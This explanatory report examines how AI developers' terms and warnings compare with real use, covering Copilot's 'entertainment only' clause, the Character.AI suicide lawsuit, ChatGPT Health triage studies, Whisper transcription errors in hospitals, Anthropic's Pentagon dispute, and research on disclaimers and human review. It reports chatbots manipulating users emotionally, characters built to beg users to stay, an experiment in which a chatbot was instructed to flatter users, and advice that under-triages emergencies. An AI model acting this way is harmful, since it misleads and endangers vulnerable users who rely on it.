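None of the four companies makes a comparable promise about accuracy in its standard terms. xAI and OpenAI both tell users not to treat output as their only source of facts or as professional advice, and Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs "may not always be accurate". ITPro's *'That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today'* compares some of the wording.

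There are practical reasons for the difference. A developer can reduce copying by comparing output with known works, but it has no list of all true statements to check against. The possible losses from false statements also vary far more, since a wrong interest rate would cost nothing in a film script but could cost millions in a loan agreement. Developers were already facing lawsuits over copyright in their training data, so defending customers against similar claims probably added less to their risk than guaranteeing every answer would have.

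### Copilot "for entertainment purposes only"

Microsoft once described Copilot as entertainment, going further than a warning about errors. The wording goes back to 2023, when the chatbot was part of the search engine Bing. Microsoft's *Bing Conversational Experiences and Image Creator Terms* stated that the services were "for entertainment purposes" and that people should not use them for "advice of any kind".

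In revised consumer terms effective 24 October 2025, the company wrote under important disclosures and warnings that "Copilot is for entertainment purposes only." It told people to use Copilot at their own risk and not to rely on it for "important advice." The company had previously warned against relying on Copilot for any advice, but had not used the word "only." It also added terms for shopping through Copilot and for Copilot Actions, which carries out tasks for users, although few people would call either of these entertainment.

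Hardly anyone seems to have noticed the clause until the following spring. According to Windows Latest, Reddit users spotted it first, and news outlets reported it in April 2026. ITPro reported that social media users compared it to the small print of psychics and ghost hunters. The clause was embarrassing because Microsoft was selling Copilot as a tool for work and building it into Windows.

Microsoft told PCMag and Windows Latest that the phrase was "legacy language" from Copilot's time in Bing. It said the wording no longer reflected how people used Copilot and that it would change it "with our next update". Microsoft's statement doesn't explain why it kept the phrase and added "only" when it rewrote the terms to make them clearer.

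According to Office Watch's *Microsoft Calls Copilot "Entertainment Only" While Selling It as a Productivity Tool*, the "entertainment only" clause appears in Copilot's terms for individuals but not in those for organisations. The consumer terms exclude Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version sold with Word, Excel and other office software, unless a particular app or service says otherwise.

That boundary has since become harder for users to see. According to Office Watch's *Two Copilot Apps Become One* (2026), Microsoft began merging its consumer and business apps in mid-August 2026, and the single app can hold both a person's work and personal accounts. The app has a tabbed design (Foley, *Microsoft Shows Off Its New Copilot 'Super App'*, 2026). An accountant who asks about a client's tax deadline from her personal account is covered by the consumer terms, even if she meant to use her work account.

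Microsoft's other documents now describe consumer Copilot as much more than entertainment. The August transparency note lists research, shopping, studying and sending email among its intended uses, and encourages people to review the output before acting on it. The September 2026 version of Microsoft's general Services Agreement, as quoted by ConductAtlas, forbids using the AI services for decisions with consequences for people's finances, jobs or rights "without appropriate human oversight", which implies that people may use them for such decisions with oversight.

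It is unclear whether Microsoft has kept its promise to change the clause. Microsoft (2026) renamed the Copilot section of the Services Agreement on 30 September and clarified which versions it covers, but its summary of the changes does not mention entertainment. The clause is in the separate Copilot terms. Under the October 2025 version, those terms prevail if they conflict with the Services Agreement, so changing the Services Agreement alone would not have removed the restriction.

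### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app in which people talk to invented characters, and it fits the description "for entertainment" much better than Copilot does. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, spent months talking to characters on the app, mainly one based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its two founders, and Google.

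The app displayed a notice reminding users that everything the characters said was made up. The notice addressed the risk of users believing false statements, but Garcia's case did not depend on her son having believed any. She claimed that the app had drawn a child into an emotional and sexualised relationship that damaged his mental health. A teenager can become attached to a character he knows is invented, as readers of novels do, but this character also replied to him personally at any hour.

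Garcia alleged harm from the relationship with the chatbot itself. Such harm can occur even when nobody relies on the output being correct, so the usual reason for considering creative use low-risk does not rule it out.

The companies asked the court to dismiss the case before trial. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would support a legal claim. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal district court for the Middle District of Florida let most of Garcia's claims continue, including those for product liability and wrongful death.

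Conway treated the app as a product where the claims arose from defects in the app itself rather than from ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included failing to confirm users' ages and giving users no way to exclude indecent content. This only partly answered the question of whether software counts as a product.

The company also argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States, barred the claims. It compared the app to video games, which the Supreme Court protects as speech. Conway rejected the comparison. As the Emerging Litigation Podcast summarises her reasoning, games express what their creators intend, while a language model responds to queries on the basis of the text it learned from. The companies "fail to articulate", she wrote in a passage quoted by Futurism, "why words strung together by an LLM are speech." (An LLM is a large language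 model.)

The judge was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", the Free Speech Center at Middle Tennessee State University reported, but she did not rule that it was not speech. She also accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive the output. The title of the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025), overstates the order.

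Google also remained in the case. Garcia alleged that Google had supplied technical infrastructure and had decided in 2021 not to launch the underlying model, after employees worried that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to its text. Conway thought this could support an inference that Google knew the product was defective. Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* notes that Conway could not consider evidence of any corrective steps taken after 2021, because it was too early in the case. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that she dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, because Garcia had not properly alleged outrageous conduct.

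The parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle on confidential terms. No jury decided whether the app was defective or whether it caused Setzer's death, and no court decided how much the notice about invented characters should count. Other judges can follow Conway's reasoning but don't have to.

### Fiction, design and free speech

Critics of the ruling see a threat to fiction in general. FIRE, a free speech organisation, argues in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades and that Conway analysed the question only cursorily. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, also argues that her doubts about whether chatbot output is speech are mistaken.

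In an older case about role-play, *Watters v. TSR*, a Kentucky mother sued the publisher of *Dungeons & Dragons* after her son's suicide, saying he had become absorbed in the game and lost touch with reality. A federal district court ruled for the publisher in 1989, partly on First Amendment grounds. The appeals court affirmed in 1990 on ordinary injury law and left the constitutional question open. If publishers had to pay whenever a vulnerable player came to harm, they would have reason to remove death and despair from games that millions of people play safely. A chatbot company facing the same liability could make its characters blander for adults as well.

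Garcia's lawyers reply that the case is about the product's design rather than ideas. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) describes the central issue as whether the model behind the app is defective and whether its harm to young people was foreseeable. In written testimony to the Senate that September, Garcia (2025) objected to features such as a memory that builds a psychiatric profile of children. The publisher of *Dungeons & Dragons* sold rulebooks, whereas the app takes part in each conversation, remembers what a particular user has confided and writes the next line.

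This reply works well for some of the alleged defects. A company can check ages, let parents set limits or interrupt a six-hour session without changing what any character may say to an adult. If a court required these measures, they would affect fiction about as much as a cinema's age limit does. In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s, a change that did not affect adults' stories.

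Conway's distinction between defects in the app and expressions within it is less convincing when the alleged defect is the character's manner. Suppose a company trains its characters to say that they miss the user and to beg him to stay. That is a design choice that may keep people on the app longer. But lovers who beg someone to stay are also common in fiction, and the only way to correct the supposed defect is to change the character's lines, so the distinction does not settle this example.

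## Where the models are actually used and how they are promoted

Users, deployers and developers all depart from the stated limits. Users rely on answers that developers tell them in the terms not to rely on. Deployers build models into products that developers warn against in the documentation, and developers advertise uses that they disclaim. Most available figures are about users because they come from people's own chatbot accounts and exclude products that businesses build.

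### What people ask ChatGPT to do

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of ChatGPT, covers the service from its launch to July 2025, when about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. A language model sorted messages into 24 topics, so nobody needed to read private conversations. Several of the researchers worked at OpenAI. According to the company's summary, *How people are using ChatGPT*, the sample was 1.5 million conversations, and about 70% of use was unrelated to work.

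Writing fiction accounted for only 1.4% of ChatGPT use, compared with 10.6% for editing or criticising text that the user supplied, according to Orland's *What do people actually use ChatGPT for?* (2025). UNU's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* puts games and role-play at 0.4% of messages. Health, fitness, beauty and self-care made up 5.7%, about four times the share for fiction, but that category includes both cosmetic topics such as skincare and medical ones such as chest pain.

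Image generation has since raised the share of creative use. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that multimedia reached 7.8% of messages after the company released a new image generator in April 2026. Not all of those messages are creative, because the category also includes image analysis, which could cover a question about a photo of a rash.

The shares also depend on whose chats researchers can get. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) draws on WildChat, a collection of conversations from people who got free access to a chatbot in return for sharing what they typed. Self-expression accounts for 16.7% of the Australian chats. Practical guidance accounts for 14.7%, about half OpenAI's worldwide figure of 28.8%.

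Law and money are harder to measure because OpenAI's 24 topics have no category for either. A tenant's question about an eviction might be counted as specific information or as how-to advice. Anthropic's first Economic Index report, from February 2025, matched conversations with Claude to the tasks of different occupations. About 37% of conversations matched computing tasks, 10% arts and media, 6% business and finance, and 1% legal work. These figures don't separate advice from other work, so a solicitor editing a contract and a tenant trying to understand one could both count as legal.

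In September 2025 Anthropic also reported that in 77% of the business traffic it sampled, customers handed tasks over to Claude more or less whole. Its review conditions are meant to address this kind of delegation in high-stakes areas. But the figure covers every kind of task, and Anthropic could not see whether anyone checked the results afterwards.

OpenAI's newest figures, *Signals individual data* (2026), have a similar gap. They run to September 2026 but exclude enterprise accounts, so they would not include a hospital's use of a model.

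### How many people ask about their health

In January 2026, OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* reported that more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages were about healthcare and that over 40 million people a day asked about it. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*, the number asking each week rose from 230 million in January to 300 million in July.

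Wrong answers to many of these questions couldn't injure anyone. Americans send nearly 2 million messages a week about health insurance, for example. But if one in a hundred of the 40 million daily users asked a question where a wrong answer could injure them, that would be 400,000 people a day.

Survey estimates of how many people use AI for health vary. In an OpenAI survey, three in five American adults said they had used AI tools for their health in the previous three months. In a 2024 poll by KFF, a health policy research organisation, 17% said they used chatbots for health information at least once a month. Use grew between the two surveys, but "AI tools" is also a broader term than "chatbots", so it's hard to say how much of the difference reflects growth.

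People who ask ChatGPT about a symptom don't break OpenAI's rule on advice, which now applies to those who build tools for others. They go against OpenAI's terms only if they treat the answer as a substitute for professional advice. Message counts can't show how often that happens, because someone who asks about a rash may also see a doctor.

The standard advice to ask a professional is least practical for people who turn to a chatbot when clinics are closed or hospitals are far away. OpenAI found that seven in ten health conversations in the United States took place outside normal clinic hours. It also counted more than 580,000 healthcare messages a week from places over 30 minutes' drive from a general hospital. These users may also be the most likely to act on what the chatbot tells them.

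### How risky the answers are

OpenAI's usage figures show how many questions people ask, but not how good the answers are. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) graded answers from real conversations. They paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their complete ChatGPT histories, which contained 202,590 conversations. Health's share ranged from 5.4% of conversations in Pakistan to 11.6% in Brazil.

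A Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then scored each health answer from 1 to 7 for safety, and each conversation took the score of its worst answer. The median conversation scored 6, but the share scoring 3 or less, which the researchers count as high-risk, ranged from 20.6% in Nigeria to 26.3% in Pakistan. For questions about symptoms or existing conditions, the share was between 33% and 48%. Common failures included unsafe doses, missing warnings and not sending people to a doctor.

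Gemini then rescored the same answers using a profile of each user drawn from that person's earlier chats. The share rated high-risk rose by 13 to 17 percentage points. Fitness advice, which had looked among the safest, became some of the riskiest. A plan for lifting heavy weights is fine for most adults but not for someone who mentioned a recent surgery in a chat a month earlier.

These are estimates of risk, and nobody checked whether the users came to harm. Gemini rated the conversations instead of a clinician, and the donors were paid online workers who aren't representative of their countries' populations. One of the researchers read 128 conversations that Gemini had rated high-risk and found a specific failure in each. This makes false alarms less of a concern, although a panel of doctors would have been a stronger check.

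The high-risk share rose with each model generation from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell in India and Nigeria with GPT-5.2. The rise may not mean the models got worse, since people may have asked harder questions as they came to trust them.

People also ask health questions of products whose terms are even less suited to them. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella cite a study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, about one in five of which concerned the user's own symptoms or conditions. Copilot's consumer terms described it as for entertainment only.

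### What ChatGPT Health invites and disclaims

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a separate space for health conversations, on 7 January 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) invited people to connect their medical records and get help understanding recent test results, and suggested questions such as "How's my cholesterol trending?" It also said the product was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment", a disclaimer that Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Health as a ‘Dedicated Space’ for Medical Questions* quotes from the fine print.

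Early users had more than 70% of their ChatGPT health conversations outside the separate health space, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). When OpenAI opened the feature to American adults generally on 23 July, it therefore let ChatGPT use connected records in any conversation, with the user's permission. For example, ChatGPT can now consider a user's medications when answering a question about dinner.

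OpenAI's invitation and its disclaimer are arguably consistent, because explaining what a potassium test measures and preparing questions for an appointment are not diagnosis. Patients have long used leaflets and websites for both. Connected records could also help with the problem that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found, because a model with access to a user's surgical history can better warn against heavy lifting.

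But OpenAI's promotion goes further than leaflets. Its January report describes Ayrin Santoso, a tax professional in San Francisco whose mother in Indonesia suddenly lost her vision. The family attributed it to fatigue. Santoso entered the symptoms into ChatGPT, which warned of a hypertensive crisis (dangerously high blood pressure) and a possible stroke. Her mother went to hospital and recovered most of her sight.

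OpenAI is entitled to be pleased with that outcome. But Santoso had used ChatGPT to work out what might be wrong and how urgently her mother needed care, which most people would call something close to diagnosis. If ChatGPT had agreed with the family that the problem was fatigue, her mother might have stayed at home.

### Outside tests of ChatGPT Health

Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai tested this kind of judgment. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) calls their study, published in *Nature Medicine* on 23 February, the first independent safety evaluation of the product.

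Researchers tested ChatGPT Health on 60 cases that clinicians had written across 21 areas of medicine. They presented each case in 16 versions, which produced 960 responses, and compared the chatbot's advice with the urgency that three physicians had independently assigned. *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, from the American Academy of Family Physicians, reports that the chatbot did well in the two middle categories of urgency. At the extremes, it rated 65% of non-urgent cases as too urgent and 52% of emergencies as not urgent enough.

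The missed emergencies included early respiratory failure and diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, according to epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026). The chatbot recognised classic emergencies such as stroke, so the result is compatible with Santoso's story. Medical Economics reports that the chatbot sometimes named the warning signs in its explanation but still advised waiting.

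A remark playing down the symptoms multiplied the odds of a shift towards less urgent advice by 11.7. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. As an illustration, if 5% of answers shifted without such a remark, about 38% would shift with one. This is worrying because relatives often play symptoms down, as Santoso's family did.

The Mount Sinai test used written cases, whereas a real user might mention a new symptom halfway through, or ignore the advice and call an ambulance. It also covers the product as it was within weeks of launch. OpenAI says that a later model, GPT-5.5 Instant, recognises the need for urgent care much better, and that every GPT-5.6 model beat GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's own test. Researchers would have to repeat the Mount Sinai test to learn how often the better model still sends home someone who needs emergency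 care, because the comparison doesn't show this.

### Exam scores and rival health products

Developers were promoting their models' professional ability well before ChatGPT Health. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. OpenAI's usage policy at the time forbade tailored legal advice unless a qualified person reviewed it.

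In 2024, Eric Martínez, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, showed that GPT-4's claimed bar exam percentile seemed to rest on a comparison with February candidates, many of whom had already failed the exam. Compared with July candidates, GPT-4 scored below the 69th percentile, and among those who passed, it was at about the 48th. The exam also doesn't test whether a model will invent precedents when it is used for a client's case.

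Other companies have also invited people to use their models for health. In October 2024 Elon Musk, who runs xAI, urged people to submit X-rays and MRI scans to Grok for analysis. In January 2026, days after OpenAI's launch, Anthropic let some American subscribers connect their health records to Claude.

| Product | What the developer invited or advertised | What it disclaimed or required |
|---|---|---|
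| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Bar exam score around the top 10% | Qualified review of tailored legal advice |
| Grok (October 2024) | Submitting scans for analysis | Not a substitute for professional advice |
| ChatGPT Health (January 2026) | Connecting records to understand test results | Not for diagnosis or treatment |
| Claude with health records (January 2026) | Summarising a medical history and explaining results | Qualified review where results guide treatment, under the November 2026 policy |
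| Health in ChatGPT (July 2026) | Comparing new results with old ones in any conversation | Can make mistakes; check important information and discuss decisions with a clinician |

Anthropic's written policy puts it in the most awkward position, because it sets a condition where OpenAI mostly gives a warning. The wording leaves unclear whether that condition also applies to people who ask about their own results. If it does, Anthropic sells a feature that makes its own rule easy to break.

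### Whisper in hospitals

A deployer can ignore a developer's warning without breaking any contract, as with OpenAI's speech recognition model, Whisper. OpenAI released it in September 2022 under the permissive MIT licence. In the model card, OpenAI warned that the output might include words nobody had spoken, and recommended against using Whisper in high-risk settings such as decision-making, where errors could have serious consequences.

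When the sound is unclear or stops, Whisper may produce plausible words that nobody said, for much the same reason that chatbots make up people's birthdays.

Allison Koenecke and colleagues measured this in their 2024 study *Careless Whisper* by running 13,140 short clips through the model in 2023. The speakers included people with aphasia, a language disorder, who tend to pause for longer. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole invented phrases or sentences, and the rate was somewhat higher for speakers with aphasia. Nearly 40% of the inventions were harmful in some way, for example by adding violence to an innocent account.

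Even at a rate of one clip in a hundred, inventions could be common in medical appointments, because each appointment contains many clips. If each clip lasted ten seconds, a 15-minute appointment would have 90 of them, and the chance of at least one invention would be about 60%, treating the clips as independent. This is only a rough guide, because consulting rooms differ from the study's recordings.

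By then, hospitals were using tools built on Whisper. The Associated Press reported in October 2024 that over 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems, including Children's Hospital Los Angeles, had started using a tool from Nabla, which had adapted Whisper to medical language. The tool had transcribed an estimated 7 million visits.

Nabla said that it knew about the problem and was working on it, and that doctors had to edit and approve the notes. But it also deleted the original recordings, for what it called data safety reasons. Deleting the audio protects patients' privacy, but it also makes errors harder to find, because a doctor who can't remember whether a patient mentioned an allergy has no recording to check the note against.

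The 1% figure is out of date. When Koenecke's team reran the clips that had produced invented text in late 2023, most of that text no longer appeared. In March 2025 OpenAI released newer speech models that it said made fewer errors. These run on OpenAI's servers, so its usage policy applies to their users. Anyone can still download Whisper on the same terms as before.

OpenAI's attitude to the market also seems to have changed. Less than four years before its January 2026 report, the company was warning against high-risk uses of its speech model. The report features a family doctor in rural Montana who uses Oracle Clinical Assist, a tool that drafts notes of patients' visits with OpenAI's models. The report presents the tool as a way to save an overworked doctor time, and it may well do that.

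### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Hospitals could disregard Whisper's model card. The Pentagon's contract with Anthropic contained limits on use, and the Pentagon demanded that the company remove them.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what followed, based on a court's account.

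In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept that language. Amodei refused on 26 February. President Trump and Hegseth then publicly accused the company of endangering national security and called it a supply chain risk. The formal determination came on 3 March, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

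Amodei gave a different reason for each limit. He argued that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, a safety argument similar to the one for keeping a supervisor beside a robot arm. He objected to mass surveillance because it threatens people's liberties, which would be true even if Claude never made a mistake.

The Pentagon believed that the law should determine what the military may do, and that a supplier should not add its own rules. It also feared that Anthropic might enforce its views through the model. A commander who depends on Claude has reason to worry about that, because a developer can retrain its model in ways that customers can't easily inspect.

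Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws to designate it a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in California found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The judge concluded that the Pentagon had punished the company for criticising its views on AI.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing authorised tasks (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work for it.

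On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the government "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree to rehear it. The court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

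The Pentagon's worry about depending on a supplier with its own rules is a good reason to buy from someone else, but a weaker reason to apply a label that also affects other contractors. If the ruling stands, a developer that refuses to drop a safety restriction risks losing more than the contract in question, and other developers are likely to take that risk into account.

### Claude and the Maven targeting system

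The dispute did not immediately end the military's use of Claude. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, two days after Amodei's refusal. *Newsweek* reported in November 2026 that Maven, a targeting system made by the software company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The system reportedly ran Claude at the time.

This would not necessarily have broken Anthropic's terms. The limit concerned autonomous weapons, and Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision. But 1,000 targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Many officers can work in parallel, and they may have prepared some targets weeks earlier, so we can't tell from the average how long anyone spent on a particular strike. Still, the pace suggests that requiring a human decision doesn't guarantee careful review here any more than it does for a recruiter approving 300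 rankings an hour.

One of the strikes killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, while Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November. Amodei said he didn't know what part Claude had played in the strike, if any.

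## Whether warnings, human review and enforcement keep use within the stated limits

Developers rely on human review to make many high-stakes uses acceptable, and on warnings to make people who use chatbots directly more careful. They can also suspend customers who break the terms. Researchers have tested warnings and review in experiments, but outsiders have to judge enforcement mostly from what developers publish.

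### How often chatbots warn people about medical advice

Few people read terms of use, so a warning is more likely to reach them inside the chatbot's answer. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, counted how often answers included such warnings. They collected 500 questions that patients commonly search for online, covering symptoms, emergencies, medication, mental health and test results, and added 1,500 medical images. In spring 2025 they submitted each question and image three times to models released between 2022 and 2025, then searched the answers for statements such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice".

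The share of written questions answered with such a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for 2022 to 0.97% for 2025. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, while the 2025 figure averages four models, two of which gave no disclaimers. GPT-3.5 Turbo's disclaimers were also spread unevenly across topics, appearing in 80.7% of its answers on mental health but only 0.3% of those on medication safety.

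For images, the paper reports that the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but this doesn't fit its own results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave disclaimers in 68.8% of its answers about chest X-rays and in about 26% of those about mammograms and skin. Even if the other three models had given none, the average across all four would have been about 10%.

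Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, counted advice to see a doctor, which Sharma and colleagues did not. They put 227 real patients' questions about undiagnosed symptoms to four models in July 2025, and 97% of the 908 answers indicated that the patient should consult a professional. The advice tended to be more urgent when the case was more urgent. The two results are compatible, because a model can stop saying that it isn't a doctor and still tell people to see one. Advice to see a doctor is arguably more useful than the disclaimer, since it tells the patient what to do.

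Later counts of disclaimers vary too much to show a clear trend. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, which tested newer models on low back pain, reports disclaimers in 82.8% of answers to written questions but 28% of answers about images. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* reports explicit disclaimers in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers about children's hip X-rays, although Sharma and colleagues had found almost none in the late-2024 versions of that model. The wording of the questions probably has a large effect on how often disclaimers appear.

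A warning would help most if it appeared when the answer was likely to be wrong. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* tested ten fictional eye emergencies and found almost no relation between DeepSeek R1's disclaimers and how often its answers were potentially harmful. A chatbot can also warn too often. If it tells a man to see a doctor about every mild rash, he may take the same advice less seriously when he finds a lump.

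### Whether warnings reduce reliance on wrong answers

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested a fixed disclaimer in a randomised experiment with 400 people. Participants answered two logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered again after seeing advice from GPT-4o that the researchers had chosen to be often wrong. About a quarter of participants saw a line under the advice reminding them to verify it.

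On the logic questions, people who saw the disclaimer were better at following good advice and rejecting bad advice. On the jars, they moved less towards the AI's estimates but were no better at telling good estimates from bad ones. Their final accuracy did not differ significantly from the control group's on either task. However, with about 100 people in each group, the experiment could have been too small to detect a modest improvement.

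A warning can also change what people think of a chatbot without changing its effect on them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a chatbot about a real personal conflict, and the researchers had instructed the chatbot to take the participant's side. Some participants saw a banner throughout the conversation warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted it slightly less than the control group did, by between a tenth and a fifth of a standard deviation, but were about as convinced that they were in the right and about as willing to apologise.

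The results don't rule out a small effect on those beliefs. People may also find flattery harder to discount than a factual error, because they want to believe it.

Telling people to be sceptical did not reliably help with factual errors either. *Interacting with fallible AI* describes four experiments in which some participants were told to distrust the AI and check each piece of advice. The instruction improved performance in only one experiment. Paying people for accuracy had more effect in the three studies reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026). They asked the AI for advice less often and answered more accurately, although they still relied on it too much.

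There is little evidence on medical disclaimers. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, asked 115 people about 15 imaginary chatbot conversations and found no consistent link between disclaimers and people's intention to get a second opinion. The conversations with disclaimers differed from the rest in other ways, so the survey could not isolate the effect of the disclaimers.

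Warnings do little, perhaps partly because people can't check what they are told to check. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them to name possible conditions and decide where to seek help. Some used one of three models, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches. Given the full descriptions, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using them did so in under 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group.

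In more than half of a sample of 30 chats, the user's first message left out relevant details. Each model's replies still included a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but users often didn't pick it out from the wrong suggestions. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one received advice from a model to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The second person would have needed medical knowledge to see the mistake. These models are now old, and newer ones may respond with better questions.

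### When professionals check the output

Professionals have more of the knowledge needed to spot errors, but they are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people in aviation and monitoring jobs follow wrong advice from automated systems and overlook problems that the systems fail to flag.

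*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced readers, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so experience helped but did not prevent a large drop in accuracy.

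Training doctors to use AI doesn't fully protect them from its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. Those whose ChatGPT advice contained deliberate errors did significantly worse. Explanations may not help much either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate even when the system showed visual explanations.

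Other trials are more reassuring. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that only 32 of 5,264 observations (0.6%) became less accurate after the pathologist saw the AI's prediction. But the AI was wrong in only 120 of the 5,264, so the pathologists had few chances to be misled. The radiologists in Dratsch's study faced wrong suggestions about 13 times as often.

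*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in routine care, found no sign that physicians copied the chatbot's assessments into their notes. The notes looked much the same with and without the chatbot, so the physicians may have made their own assessments or paid little attention to the chatbot.

Ignoring a machine can do as much harm as trusting it too much. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave difficult kidney cases to 97 clinicians, most of them kidney specialists. Those in the AI group answered first, then saw a suggestion from GPT-5 and could change their answer. In 178 responses, the clinician was initially wrong and GPT-5 was right, but clinicians corrected only 85 of them.

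The table compares these results with those of Bean's study and of a diagnostic trial by Everett and colleagues that Bentegeac and colleagues discuss.

| Study | Measure | People without the AI | People with the AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues, general public | Named a relevant condition | Better than with the AI | Under 34.5% | 94.9% |
| Everett and colleagues, clinicians | Diagnostic accuracy | 75% | 82% or 85%, depending on the workflow | 90% |
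| Bentegeac and colleagues, mostly kidney specialists | Correct diagnosis among the top three | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, reported by Medical Economics, also found that physicians working with AI did not outperform AI alone. For some well-described diagnostic problems, a developer that requires human review may therefore be giving up some correct answers.

But in these trials the AI received a tidy written case that someone had prepared around a single diagnosis. On a ward, a clinician first has to find out, for example, that the patient stopped taking her tablets last week. A model with better average accuracy may also still make a few dangerous mistakes that a doctor would easily have caught.

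### Time, competence, independent information and authority

Besides the competence and authority that Anthropic requires, the experiments suggest that a reviewer needs time and access to other information.

Checking takes time that a business may have hoped to save. *For the record*, a review of tools that draft clinical notes, reports that clinicians in a simulation took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. It also reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. That is a reduction of about 88%, compared with 95% in the earlier illustration. Omissions are harder to catch because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there.

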